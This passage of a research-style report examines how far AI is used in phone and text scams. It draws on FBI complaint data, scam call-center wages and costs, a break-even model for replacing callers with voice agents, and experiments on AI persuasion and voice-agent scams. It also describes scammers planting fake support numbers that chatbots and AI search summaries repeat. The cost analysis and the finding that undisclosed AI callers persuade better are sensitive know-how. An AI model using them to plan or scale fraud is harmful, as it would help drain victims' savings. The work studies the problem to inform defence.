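| Tech and customer support | 574 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| All complaints to IC3 | 22,364 | 2.2% | 4.3% |

The share of losses linked to AI is eight times as high in investment fraud as in tech support scams. Part of the gap may be real, but part of it probably exists because victims of investment fraud can more easily tell that AI was used. The FBI describes investment scammers who use fake videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives. A victim who later learns that the celebrity never made the video will know that AI was involved. A tech support victim who spoke to a stranger claiming to be from Microsoft has no known voice to compare with the caller's.

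Victims also can't see what happens in the back office. If every tech support scam worked like the network that targeted Japan, with AI used for pop-ups, translation and finding victims, the FBI's count of those involving AI could still be close to zero. The Japanese victims noticed bad Japanese, which would suggest that AI wasn't used. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud likewise don't realize how far AI may be involved.

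Older people file nearly half of all tech support complaints. About 1.6 percent of all complaints from people aged 60 and over were AI-related, compared with about 2.4 percent of all other complaints. Scammers may use AI less often on older people, or older people may be less likely to suspect it.

The count can also be too high. IC3 applies the label when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", which could be true even if the scammer never used AI. For example, the victim might have mistaken an ordinary recorded message for AI, bought fake AI security software, or got the scammer's number from a chatbot.

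Undercounting is probably the bigger problem, because victims can't see the uses of AI that have the best evidence. The 1.2 percent is best read as the share of victims who noticed or suspected AI and said so. The loss amounts also don't suggest that AI was behind the biggest thefts. AI-related tech support complaints had an average loss of about $33,900, below the average for all tech support complaints, whereas AI-related losses in investment fraud were larger than average. But there were only 574 AI-related tech support complaints, so a few very large losses could reverse the tech support comparison.

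### Software on sale, and bots that call shops

In 2024, the news site 404 Media obtained internal data from a scam call center that ran on Voiso, a commercial product for ordinary customer service centers. Voiso sells some AI features, including one that detects when a call has gone to voicemail. 404 Media's *‘AI Call Center Software’ Is Powering a Scam Call Center* said it was unclear whether the scammers used these features. Some retellings left this out, including Frank on Fraud's *Scammers Exploit AI Call Center Software To Scale Up*, which said that the scammers had signed up for the AI.

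The leak shows that a scam center can buy the same software as a legitimate business. The center made more than 80,000 calls in one campaign involving a cryptocurrency exchange, and it also ran recovery scams on people who had already lost money. Even if it used the AI features, skipping voicemail would save workers time only between conversations. That saving matters less to a tech support scam, because most of its leads call in.

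Retailers report calls from something closer to a real voice agent. Pindrop, a company that sells voice security to call centers, told the news site Axios that three in ten fraud attempts against major retailers were AI-generated, and that one large retailer was getting more than 1,000 such calls a day. Frank on Fraud's *Professional Refund Fraud 2.0 Isn't Human* describes one such call. A "robotic and patchy" voice said that a package was lost and asked for a refund. The caller had a real customer's name and order number, and the retailer's employee issued the refund.

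This is retail refund fraud, which is easier for a bot than a refund scam. The employee has to take the call, has a procedure for giving refunds and is spending the company's money, while a refund scammer has to get a frightened person to send away their own savings. Pindrop also has a commercial interest in high numbers, and its figures depend on its own software for recognizing synthetic voices. But if the figures are even close to right, fraudsters can already run voice bots in bulk, and a clumsy bot is worth running when failed calls cost almost nothing.

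Text scams show the same gap between what is for sale and what scammers use. Researchers at Human Security, a company that fights bots, bought a kit for running many phones at once and took it apart. They estimated that a romance or investment scam operation could run one for $2,790 a month, with AI handling conversations (Muncaster, 2026, *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem*). This shows that such kits are on sale, but not how many scammers have replaced their workers with one. Workers in the Southeast Asian compounds behind much romance and investment fraud have mostly described AI that translates and polishes messages (The Pioneer, 2026, *Amrita university finds AI is accelerating online scams, trafficking networks*).

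### Fake support numbers in chatbot answers

Scammers can also profit from AI that their victims use. People who need help often search for a company's phone number, and scammers have long planted fake ones online. Chatbots and AI search summaries now repeat some of these numbers.

In February 2026, during a winter storm that canceled more than 5,000 US flights, researchers at the security company F-Secure asked ChatGPT for airlines' customer service numbers. Scammers answered several of the numbers it gave. ChatGPT gave one number for more than one airline, and the person who picked up said "Microsoft Customer Support". In *Trust Under Attack*, Squire suspects that an existing tech support scam was reusing its phone line. This is one of the few findings that link a language model directly to a tech support scam, though the scammers may not have used one themselves.

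Other evidence comes from individual victims and from companies that study such attacks:

- In 2024, a man found a suspicious "Facebook support" number through Google and asked Meta's chatbot whether it was real. The chatbot wrongly confirmed it, as Willison (2024), in *31st May 2024*, noted.
- A business owner trying to reach the cruise line Royal Caribbean got a scammer's number from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of search results, according to Android Authority.
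- Someone looking for the Indian delivery service Swiggy reached a fake agent who asked them to share their screen and approve a payment request. The service had no phone line at all, Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* reported.
- The security company Aurascape found scam numbers in answers from the AI search engine Perplexity as well as in AI Overviews, according to Gizmodo.

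WIRED also investigated scam phone numbers in Google's AI Overviews, and Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) summarized its findings. Nobody seems sure how the numbers get there, but the best guess is that scammers post them next to company names on obscure pages, and the AI picks them up without checking. In a statement quoted on the link blog skybrian, Google told WIRED that its protections are "highly effective" at keeping scams out of AI Overviews.

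These leads could be unusually good because the caller has a real problem, wants help and thinks the number is the company's. Search results show a fake number next to others, while a chatbot may give only one number. If planting numbers costs less than search ads or pop-ups, it would lower the cost of a lead, which matters more once talking to people becomes cheap.

The tests show that chatbots give out scammers' phone numbers, and the victims' stories show that people call them. Nobody seems to have measured what share of a scam center's calls come this way, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice. F-Secure ran its test during a travel emergency, and the chatbots' answers may have changed since.

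### What would settle the question

Police probably hold the most useful data. Seized computers should contain accounts with AI companies, invoices, payrolls and call logs. A simple tally would help, such as how many of the last 20 centers raided had paid for a language model or a voice agent, and what they used it for. The CBI took computers, storage devices and phones in the Japanese case, so it may be possible to check Microsoft's claims about AI there.

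Phone records could show whether software is making the calls. A human caller can hold only one conversation at a time, so if a center with 24 workers has 200 calls in progress, most of those calls have no worker on the line. Recorded messages could also explain this, but those calls tend to be short and identical. The companies that route calls to scam centers charge by the call, so they should have these records. Investigators could get them with a court order, without locating the call center.

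Researchers could also call the scammers. Tech support pop-ups display a phone number, so a team could call a random sample every few months and note whether a person or a machine answers. This would show how often machines answer and how that changes over time, which no current source does. The calls would reveal more about openers than closers, because a center might use software to screen callers and pass the promising ones to a person. Synthetic voices are also getting harder to recognize. Scam baiters already make such calls informally, and repeating Wood and colleagues' analysis on newer videos would be a cheap way to start.

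IC3 puts fake celebrity videos, cloned voices and phone numbers from chatbots under one label. It could separate these uses by asking victims whether they thought the caller was a machine and where they got the number. India, where many of the centers are, has no national figure even for voice-cloning fraud, according to the opinion piece *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026). The FBI's figures for 2026 will allow the first comparison between years. A rise could mean that scammers are using more AI or only that victims have become quicker to suspect it, so it would help to ask victims why they suspected AI.

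## What scam labor costs and what a machine would save

Scam callers in India seem to cost their employers roughly 5 to 9 cents for each minute they spend talking to a possible victim, about the same as the cheapest voice agents. Replacing the callers would save little, and a machine that was even slightly less persuasive could lose more money than it saved. Automation makes more sense at the start of a call, when the call center is still finding out who might pay.

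These are rough estimates from police statements, court records and interviews with scammers. Nobody seems to have published the full financial accounts of a scam call center.

### What callers earn

Most of the wage figures come from Indian police, who question the people they arrest. In November 2026, police in Gurugram, near Delhi, arrested 17 people at a center that posed as Apple customer service. Rediff's *How Gurugram Police Uncovered An International IPhone Cyber Fraud Racket* (2026) reports that its callers earned 30,000 to 50,000 rupees a month (about $315 to $525) plus commission. The Pioneer's *Police bust call center in Gurugram for cheating US nationals, 18 arrested* reports that staff at a center police raided in 2024 earned about 30,000 rupees a month, and the man accused of running it about 150,000 ($1,800).

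TRT World's *How Indian scammers built a multi-billion-dollar global fraud empire* draws on interviews with about a dozen scammers. One, who managed five or six people in a poor district of Haryana, said 25,000 rupees a month ($300) was enough to recruit someone there, and the best scammers earned about 100,000 ($1,200). Scammers may exaggerate, but a fourfold gap between beginners and top earners suggests that persuasive workers are scarce.

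Commission rates are harder to find. Udayavani's *Fake call centre busted in Gurugram; 15 women among 17 held* describes a different fraud, involving fake jobs and loans, in which callers got 10,000 to 20,000 rupees a month plus 2 percent of the money they took. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Nachiket Banwari received 3 percent of the company's revenue, or $222,334, in the Capstone tech support case. He may have been a manager rather than a closer.

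NDTV's *Fake Call Centre Targeting US Citizens Busted In Gurugram, 11 Arrested* describes a center where callers worked on commission, with no mention of a salary, and victims lost $10,000 to $20,000 each. If the callers earned only commission, a failed call cost the owner nothing in wages. A voice agent would cost money even on failed calls.

At centers that do pay salaries, someone who works 200 hours a month for $315 to $525 earns about $1.60 to $2.60 an hour, or 3 to 4 cents a minute. The hourly wage is close to the $2 that Heiding assumed for a worker in the Philippines. Callers spend part of each shift waiting for calls, so the owner pays 5 to 9 cents per minute of talk if they talk for half the shift, and 11 to 18 cents if they talk for a quarter of it.

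The owner also has to pay for a place to work. TRT World puts the cost of setting up a center for 10 to 40 people at more than 2 million rupees ($24,000), excluding rent. For 25 workers, that is nearly $1,000 each. Centers also move often. One scammer said the team tried to move every six months, and the Gurugram center had spent two months at its last address and six at the one before. If a center moved every six months and had to replace all its equipment, setup would add $160 a month to the cost of each worker, which is a third to a half of the wage. The actual cost is presumably lower because the team can take its laptops.

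### What one sale costs

Wages are only part of what a center spends to get one payment. It also pays for leads, call routing, commissions and cashing out.

Hunter Mello sold $20 million worth of pop-up calls, and Richard Nolan's platform routed 15 million calls. If these were the same calls, each lead cost about $1.33, but they may only partly overlap, so the real price could be higher or lower. Centers also trade leads with one another. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, two executives of a call-routing business admit that they put tech support scammers who wanted to buy calls in touch with others who wanted to sell them.

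The best figure for call length is from 2016, when *Dial One for Scam*, a study of tech support scams, found that calls lasted 17 minutes on average and that scammers asked for about $291. Scammers now ask for more. Scammers at the Gurugram center asked for $500 to $1,000, and the center in the U.S. Department of Justice's *US v. Ankur Khemani, et al* billed victims between $300 and $1,500.

Cash-out fees vary with the method. Nexway kept 7 percent of Tech Live Connect's new card charges, and Zhao Wang's parcel crew kept at least 18 percent. Many recent Indian cases involve gift cards. In December 2026, police raided a fake Apple support center whose victims had bought cards worth $50 to $500. Rediff's *Gurugram Police Uncover Major Cyber Fraud Targeting US Citizens* (2026) reports that the scammers turned the cards into cash through hawala, an informal network of brokers who move money outside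 banks. The center in a Palghar bungalow also used hawala, according to Rediff. Police haven't said what the brokers charged.

The table puts these figures together for a fake repair that sells for $750. The conversion rates are invented, because real ones aren't public.

| Cost | Basis | If 1 caller in 20 pays | If 1 caller in 100 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | $1.33 a call | $27 | $133 |
| Call routing | 13 cents a call | $3 | $13 |
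| Talk time | 17 minutes a call at 5 to 9 cents | $17–31 | $85–153 |
| Commission | 2 to 3 percent of the sale | $15–23 | $15–23 |
| Cash-out | 7 to 18 percent of the sale | $53–135 | $53–135 |
| Total | | $115–219 | $299–457 |

With good leads, cash-out is the largest cost, and wages and commission together take 4 to 7 percent of the sale. With poor leads, wages and commission take 13 to 23 percent, because the center pays for 99 failed calls for every sale. Lower calling costs would therefore help most at a center that buys poor leads.

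The table probably overstates talk time, because the 17-minute average comes from researchers who stayed on the line, and many real callers presumably hang up sooner. The routing cost is too low because 13 cents was only Nolan's profit, not the whole fee. The table also leaves out managers, rent and equipment.

### What a voice agent costs

Companies that sell voice agents to ordinary businesses charged very roughly 5 to 30 cents a minute in 2024 and 2025, depending on the quality of the speech and the language model behind it. At those rates, a 17-minute call would cost between 85 cents and $5.10, though prices have probably fallen since. An Indian caller who talks for half of each shift costs between 85 cents and $1.53 for the same call.

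The cheapest voice agent costs about as much as the cheapest caller, and an expensive agent costs several times more. Heiding came to a similar conclusion about AI voices and Philippine wages. Both wage estimates are well below the $5 assumed in the earlier break-even example, so the savings are smaller.

Cheaper AI would change this, but even a free voice agent could save a center at most the caller's wage, about $1.50 per call on these figures. The center could save more if its callers were idle most of the time, because it would pay for a voice agent only while the agent was talking. A pop-up campaign, for example, may produce many calls at once and then none for an hour, and software could handle both without the center paying people to wait.

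Savings could also be larger where callers cost more. A center in India that targets Japan needs Japanese speakers, who are presumably harder to find there than English speakers. The owners of the network that targeted Japan apparently settled for callers who spoke poor Japanese.

Besides saving wages, automation would leave no office for police to raid. At the Pitampura center in Delhi, police seized 4.1 million rupees in cash (about $43,000) and an SUV, The Hitavada reported. The owner of an automated operation would still need someone to set up and monitor the software, and could lose access to it if the supplier noticed what the calls were for.

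### What insiders say about scam compounds

The most detailed account of how a scam business divides its labor comes from Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed 145 romance-baiting insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 had more senior roles, such as team leader, money launderer and AI specialist.

The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans sketched by trafficking victims and staffing data confirmed by personnel staff. Of the division's staff, 87 percent made the first contact or built trust with victims. The other 13 percent handled the payment stage, management, money laundering and technical systems. Once a victim trusted the scammer enough, workers had to hand the victim over to senior staff.

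The 87 percent is a share of people, and their share of costs is probably smaller. Many of the workers were there by force, and managers charged them for living in the compound. One insider described a bill for "breathing seaside air". If a worker costs little more than food and guards, the insiders' claim that trafficked labor was cheaper than a language model is more plausible. The 13 percent also includes people whose jobs don't involve persuasion, so closers make up less than 13 percent.

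All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024, when the researchers began asking about AI, said they used ChatGPT every day. At least three quarters described using AI to polish the tone of messages, translate them, or draft replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35 percent described more ambitious uses, such as AI-written greetings, shared collections of prompts, or having one worker run many AI-assisted chats at once. Some reports suggested that software was automating the first contact, but none described it building trust from start to finish.

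This is good evidence about what AI did in these compounds, because the insiders had worked there and their accounts agreed. However, the researchers found the insiders through aid groups and survivor networks, so they would have found few people from a gang that had already replaced its workers with AI.

The results are hard to apply to phone scams. A worker in a compound may keep up dozens of text chats, but a caller can talk to only one person at a time. In a chat, the worker can take a minute to read an AI-written reply before sending it. On the phone, a long pause or an odd answer could end the scam, and the handover to a closer has to happen while the victim waits. Phone scammers may thus gain more from a machine that can hold many conversations at once, but the machine also has to be better.

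### When replacing a person pays

A center should replace a caller with a machine only if the machine saves more on calls than it loses in payments. Suppose that *p* is the conversion rate, *V* is what the center keeps from a victim who pays, after cash-out and commission, and *c* is the cost of a call. The average profit per call is then *p* × *V* − *c*. The machine earns more than the person if

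(*p*_human − *p*_machine) × *V* < *c*_human − *c*_machine.

The left side is the money lost because the machine persuades fewer people, and the right side is the money saved on each call. The price of the lead cancels because the center pays it either way.

Suppose that each victim brings in $1,000 and that the machine saves $1.50 per call. That saving covers a drop of at most 0.15 percentage points in the conversion rate, since 0.15 percent of $1,000 is $1.50. If human callers convert 5 percent of leads, the machine has to convert at least 4.85 percent, so it must be at least 97 percent as persuasive. These numbers are invented, but a saving of $1.50 is near the top of the range at Indian wages.

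In the earlier example, a voice agent only a third as persuasive as a person still covered its costs. That isn't enough to justify replacing a caller who does better, but a weak voice agent could still be worth using for calls that nobody would otherwise make.

Commission makes replacing human callers a little more attractive, because the center wouldn't pay it to a machine. If the center pays a human caller $30 for each $1,000 it keeps, the same payment is worth $1,030 when a machine gets it. The machine then needs to convert 4.71 percent of leads instead of 4.85 percent, so its conversion rate can fall about twice as far below a person's. It still has to convert about 94 percent as many leads as a person.

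The condition is easier to meet for callers who were unlikely to pay. If only one caller in 1,000 would have paid, the center loses at most $1 per call by giving them to a machine, even if the machine never persuades anybody, and it saves $1.50. The center can't tell in advance which callers these are, so the opener has to find out.

Mistakes also matter less at this stage, provided that the machine passes on the calls it is unsure about. Passing on a bad prospect wastes a few minutes of a closer's time, while a closer who fails loses the whole payment.

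Suppose that 100 people call, an opener spends five minutes with each, and five of them go on to pay $1,000 each. The openers' time costs $25 to $45. A free machine that wrongly passed on ten hopeless callers would waste about two hours of closers' time, which costs $6 to $11 at the same wages. But losing a single payer would wipe out the savings from at least 2,200 calls, so even a machine used only for screening would have to send nearly every promising caller to a person.

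This suggests that centers will automate screening before closing, and that centers with poor leads will do so first. The evidence so far fits this prediction. The robocall ring described earlier used recordings for the first contact and people for the persuasion, and Gressel and colleagues heard of automation mainly in the early stages. The prediction could fail if machines became more persuasive than the average caller. The left side of the condition would then be negative, and replacing people would pay even if it saved no wages. The evidence on whether machines can be that persuasive comes from experiments rather than call centers.

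### Gold couriers and the Noida center

The caller's wage matters less when the payment is larger. Gold courier scams are the extreme case, with an average loss of about $430,000 in 2025 complaints to the FBI. If all of them began as tech support or government impersonation scams, they made up less than 1 percent of complaints about those two frauds but about 11 percent of the losses.

Suppose a caller spends 40 hours talking to one of these victims, and the center keeps half of the money. The caller's wages for those hours are about $105, and the center's half is $215,000. A free machine would save the $105, but the center would end up with less money if the machine lost more than about one in 2,000 of the victims a caller would have kept. It's hard to see why an owner would take that risk.

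The cost of collecting the gold would stay the same. The courier in the St. Louis case flew in from Florida, and the plane ticket may have cost more than the caller's wages. Couriers and handlers also run the highest risk of arrest, so they presumably want a good share, but there are no reliable figures for how much they get.

In December 2025, India's CBI, working with the FBI, raided a call center in Noida and arrested six people. Its callers had posed as technicians and as officials of US agencies such as the Drug Enforcement Administration. The FBI linked the network to more than 600 victims and $48.7 million in losses, an average of about $80,000 per victim. The money moved through cryptocurrency and bank transfers.

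The Noida figures are uncertain. The Statesman's *CBI busts transnational cybercrime racket in Noida with FBI help* cites the US Embassy's figure of $8.5 million in losses. If that total covered the same 600 people, the average loss would be about $14,000. The FBI's higher figure draws on complaints to IC3, so investigators may have connected more victims to the center later.

Even at the lower average of $14,000, a machine would save little on wages, since ten hours of a caller's time costs at most $26, or about 0.2 percent of the theft. Most of the cost of such a scam is in finding people with savings, moving their money, and paying closers for their skill. Of these, a machine closer would save only the closers' pay, which at a 3 percent commission is about $420 on a $14,000 theft. The commission is therefore a better reason than the wage to automate closing.

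A machine that reliably got large payments would be valuable for the extra money it brought in, not for the wages it saved. Cash-out would then limit the owner's gains, because another 100 victims handing over gold would require another 100 collections.

### AI as a helper for human callers

Scam centers can also keep their human callers and use AI to suggest what to say next, translate, or summarize what the victim has said so far.

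The best evidence on this comes from lawful work. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who helped small businesses use a company's software. The company gave them an AI tool that followed their text chats with customers and suggested replies, which they could ignore. It introduced the tool gradually, which let the researchers compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet.

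Agents with the tool resolved 14 percent more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained 34 percent, while the most experienced gained very little. Agents with the tool and two months of experience did about as well as agents with more than six months of experience who worked without it. The researchers think the AI learned the best agents' habits and spread them to the others.

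Something similar could happen in a scam call center. Many workers are beginners, and centers spend time training them, so a tool that made a new recruit as useful as an experienced one would let the owner hire less skilled people and worry less when they quit. The owner might need fewer good openers, but the tool would probably help closers least.

On the earlier figures, making callers faster would save little money. If a new caller could handle 34 percent more calls per hour, the wage per call would fall by about a quarter, or at most 40 cents. If each victim brings in $1,000, raising the conversion rate by 0.04 percentage points would add as much per call. Owners therefore have more reason to want a tool that makes callers more persuasive than one that makes them faster.

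The comparison with scam callers is limited because the support agents were solving real problems for customers who wanted help, and the study measured problems solved, not people persuaded. The agents typed their replies, whereas a scam caller has to read a suggestion and say it naturally while a worried person is talking. The AI in the study had also learned from the company's own chats, which a general chatbot wouldn't have seen.

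Still, using language models to help human callers looks like a better deal for a center than replacing them. The owner keeps callers who are already skilled at getting payments and can try the tool on a few of them first. This also fits what the insiders in Southeast Asia described.

### What would settle the labor share

The labor share, the part of a scam center's takings that goes to its workers, limits what automation can save. We can only guess at this share from police figures. The Kolkata center allegedly took about 300 million rupees ($3.2 million), according to Prokerala, and police arrested 24 people there. If all 24 earned 50,000 rupees a month and the center took that money in one year, wages were about 5 percent of its takings. On the same assumptions, wages were less than 1 percent of takings at the Pitampura center, which allegedly took 1 billion rupees and where police arrested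 11 people. If the money came in over three years, both shares would triple.

How much a machine would matter to the Noida center depends on which published loss figure is used. If the center had 100 callers earning $525 a month for three years, it spent $1.9 million on wages, which is 4 percent of the FBI's loss figure but 22 percent of the embassy's. A machine that halved the wage bill would barely matter if the FBI's figure is right, but would be worth a good deal if the embassy's is.

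Bank records would be a better source. In the earlier case against an alleged co-owner of a center that cheated Japanese victims, investigators found that the center's account had received 147 million rupees (about $1.7 million) from another company between May 2023 and May 2025. The Delhi High Court's *Komal Kumar versus Central Bureau of Investigation* (2026) also mentions transfers labeled as profit shares and a payment of 1.5 million rupees ($18,000) to settle the rent. The defense says the $1.7 million came from an ordinary business deal, and the court was deciding only on bail.

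If the center paid its workers from that account, the same statements would show what share went to wages. The account shows only the money that reached India, so if prosecutors could match it to what victims in Japan paid, the difference would be roughly the cost of cash-out, meaning what the people in between kept.

Candid.Technology reported that a security researcher got into a laptop at a Noida tech support scam and found salary slips and recordings of fraudulent transactions. With call logs from the same center, an analyst could calculate the wage per minute of talk, the commission per sale and the conversion rate. Police could do the same whenever they seize a center's computers. Data from a dozen centers would be enough to show whether wages are closer to 1 percent of takings or 20 percent, and whether the share is higher in centers that sell fake repairs for a few hundred dollars.

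## Whether a machine can talk people into paying

In text chats, language models can be more persuasive than skilled people, even when asking for small donations. But in the largest phone study, a Chinese lender's machine callers collected less from late borrowers than its human callers did. Those machines followed scripts and sounded artificial, so it is unclear how well a modern voice agent would do if people mistook it for a person.

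A scam caller has to carry out the practical steps, win the victim's trust and then get the victim to hand over money. A machine could be good at one of these and poor at another, and most experiments have tested only one. Getting the money matters most for the replacement condition in the previous section.

### Carrying out the steps

In 2024, Fang and colleagues tested whether voice agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o could carry out five common phone scams: a bank transfer, a cryptocurrency transfer, a fake tax official demanding gift cards, the theft of a Gmail login, and the theft of an Instagram login. Each agent attempted its scam five times while a researcher played a gullible victim. The researchers then checked whether the scam had worked, for example whether money had left a Bank of America account.

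The agents succeeded in 9 of 25 attempts, or 36 percent. The Gmail theft worked three times out of five, and the bank transfer and the gift card scam worked once each. Successful calls lasted one to three minutes and cost less than $0.75 on average, not counting failed attempts. The one successful bank transfer cost $2.51, so if each of the four failed attempts cost as much, that success cost about $12.50 in total.

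The pretend victim went along with everything, so 36 percent is the most these agents could have achieved with real people, who hesitate and hang up. Many calls failed because the agent misheard a username or password, and others because it got lost on the bank's website. Fang and colleagues expected later agents to do better, and models have since improved a great deal at both tasks, so the 36 percent figure is now mostly of historical interest. The finding that these calls cost very little has held up better.

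### Winning trust

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested AI-run vishing, or phishing by phone, in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*. They asked 240 volunteers to play employees of an invented company who knew some confidential details. An AI voice agent then called and tried to get the details, and 52 percent of the volunteers gave them up. The share was 77 percent among volunteers who had received no warning about such calls and 33 percent among those who had received the most explicit warning.

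People have little reason to guard invented secrets, and volunteers may feel they are supposed to play along. The researchers also had no human callers for comparison, so a person might have done better or worse. The effect of the warnings is more informative because all the groups did the same task. The strongest warning cut the machine's success rate by more than half.

Gressel and colleagues compared a language model with people over a week of text messages. They told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would get to know two people on WhatsApp, but one of the two was a language model. Participants agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. The human partners also came from the university and had six hours of training in how romance-baiting scammers build trust.

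On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless mobile app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, 46 percent (about ten people) did so for the AI and 18 percent (about four) for the human. Participants also sent most of their messages to the AI and rated it higher on a combined measure of trust. Some briefly suspected it was a machine, but nearly all of them decided it was a person.

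With 22 people, a gap of six could partly be luck. Each participant dealt with both partners, so the strength of the result depends on how many people installed both apps. If everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a standard exact test gives about a 3 percent chance of a gap this large when there is no real difference. If nobody installed both, the chance is about 18 percent. The human suggested a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, so some people may also have preferred the AI's app itself. The difference in trust scores is stronger evidence, since chance would produce it less than 1 percent of the time.

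The trial shows that a language model can pass as a person for a week and that some people will then do it a small favor. This matters a lot for romance scams. It tells us less about phone scams, because the AI could wait minutes before replying and the participants had agreed to keep talking. The favor, installing a free app, also cost them nothing. Gressel and colleagues point out that their human partners lacked the months of practice that real scammers have, so an experienced scammer might have narrowed the gap with the AI.

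### Asking for money in a text chat

Two years after the first voice-agent tests, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment with real money, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They hired 18 canvassers, at £140 an hour, from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. The canvassers chatted online with people who had each received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Other participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, or with an AI that talked about something unrelated. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

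Compared with the unrelated chats, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give and got larger donations from those who gave. With nearly 2,900 participants, this is far better evidence than the app trial that an AI can beat trained people at getting a stranger to do something. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. That would matter little to a scammer, who needs to persuade the victim only for as long as the payment takes.

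The same team's experiments on political opinions suggest that the AI's advantage might shrink on the phone. The AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, even after they had practiced against it. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the best-prepared debaters disappeared.

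A voice agent has to speak at a speed that people can follow, just as a human caller does. At an ordinary speaking pace, 294 words take about two minutes, and few people would listen that long without interrupting. A person can say 54 words in about 20 seconds. Moving from typing to talking therefore helps the human more than the machine. This is an inference, since Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down when it was changing opinions, not raising money. Tone of voice may also help or hurt human callers in ways that text can't capture.

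More worryingly, false claims persuaded people in the study about as well as true ones, and how much a partner got wrong barely affected whether people felt that the partner had lied. This supports Schneier and Raghavan's early prediction that a model's tendency to make things up would help scammers. The donations came out of a £1 windfall, though, which is very different from a victim's savings.

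### Machine callers and late borrowers

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied debt collection calls at a large online lender in China. The lender uses both people and software to call borrowers about missed payments, which averaged about $160. The software understands speech, sorts the borrower's answer into one of seven categories and replies from a script in a voice that is easy to recognize as synthetic. The researchers had records of more than 22 million overdue debts from 2021 and 2022, and two of the lender's rules allowed a fair comparison between human and software callers.

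Under the first rule, the software kept nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of the loan left to repay, and human callers took over larger debts by the sixth day. Someone who owes 299 yuan is much like someone who owes 301, so a jump in repayments at exactly 300 yuan is probably due to the change of caller. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. The researchers checked that borrowers just above and below the line were similar in age, sex, education, credit score and overdue amount.

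The study measured how much of the overdue amount borrowers repaid, counting later payments as worth slightly less. The software collected less than human callers throughout the following year. The gap was widest at about one month, when human callers had collected 9 percentage points more, and was still around 5 points after a year. Some of the larger debts also started with the software, so the comparison probably understates its disadvantage in the first few days.

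The second rule created a randomized experiment with larger debts. Each month the lender set aside a random tenth of them. People called half of these borrowers from the start, while the software called the other half for four days before people took over. By the end of those four days, the software had collected 12 percentage points less, or about a quarter less than the human callers. The gap then shrank quickly:

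| Days overdue | Who was calling the software group | Gap behind the all-human group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Software | 9 points |
| 5 | Software | 12 points |
| 10 | People | 2 points |
| 30 | People | 0.8 points |
| 360 | People | 0.7 points |

The repayment gap never fully closed. Borrowers who first heard from the software were also 1 to 2 points more likely to miss each of their next 12 monthly payments. A first call from an inexperienced person, or on a weekend, reduced repayments too, but that effect faded within days. Choi and colleagues suspect a first contact with a machine does some particular harm, although they note the weaker human callers were still much better than the software.

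The quick recovery matters more for a scam center, because it suggests that a machine can handle the first contact and a person can still get most of the money. But a scammer, unlike the lender, often can't call the same person again the next day. A victim who hangs up on a machine may call a relative or the real company, and the center then loses the lead.

The software did worst over the long run with borrowers who had the lowest credit scores. Borrowers with good credit may only need a reminder, which software can give, while people who are short of money need persuading. If that explanation is right, the software's disadvantage should grow with the difficulty of the request, and it should be especially large when a scammer asks someone to empty a savings account.

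The lender's wage savings didn't fully make up for the lost repayments. After subtracting callers' pay, the software roughly matched people on the smallest debts but still did worse on larger ones when the researchers gave bigger debts more weight. In the early stage of collection, callers' fixed pay came to about 16 cents per minute of calling, two to three times the estimate for scam callers in India. A scam center would save less by using the same software, so it would need the software to perform better.

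### Why a promise to a machine may bind less

To see why the software did worse, Choi and colleagues looked at the first call each borrower answered. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds on the software than on a human caller, so instant dislike doesn't explain the gap. But they talked to the software for about half a minute less and were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay.

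Promises made to the software also seemed to mean less. Among borrowers who talked to a human caller, those who made a promise were 25 percentage points more likely to pay by the end of that day than those who made none. With the software, the gap was only 13 points. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less moral duty toward a machine, or less shame about letting it down. Earlier research has found that people don't like breaking promises, and that they feel less guilt about taking advantage of machines.

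Borrowers chose whether to promise, so some of the difference may reflect which borrowers promised rather than the effect of promising. The lender also let human callers record a promise to pay by the end of the next day, while the software recorded only promises to pay the same day. That should have lowered the share of promises to people that were kept on the day of the call, yet borrowers kept them more often, so the recording rule doesn't explain the result.

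Other evidence is mixed. Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026), in *AI in Debt Collection*, asked 3,514 people in Europe to read the script of a debt call with either a human or an AI assistant. Both groups trusted the information equally. Those who read the human version were slightly more willing to return a favor (an estimated 72 percent against 69 percent) and felt more judged by the caller. These differences are much smaller than the gap in China. But reading a script is a weak substitute for getting the call, and two of the three researchers work for a debt collection company.

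If the machine is less persuasive because people know what it is, hiding that should remove much of its handicap. A 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues, which Choi and colleagues cite, supports this. AI callers were as good as skilled human salespeople at getting borrowers to renew a loan, but their success rate fell by 80 percent when they said at the start of the call that they were AI. The callers were making an attractive offer, not asking for a sacrifice, but the result suggests that much of the resistance depends on what people believe about the caller.

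### Calls in which people want to help

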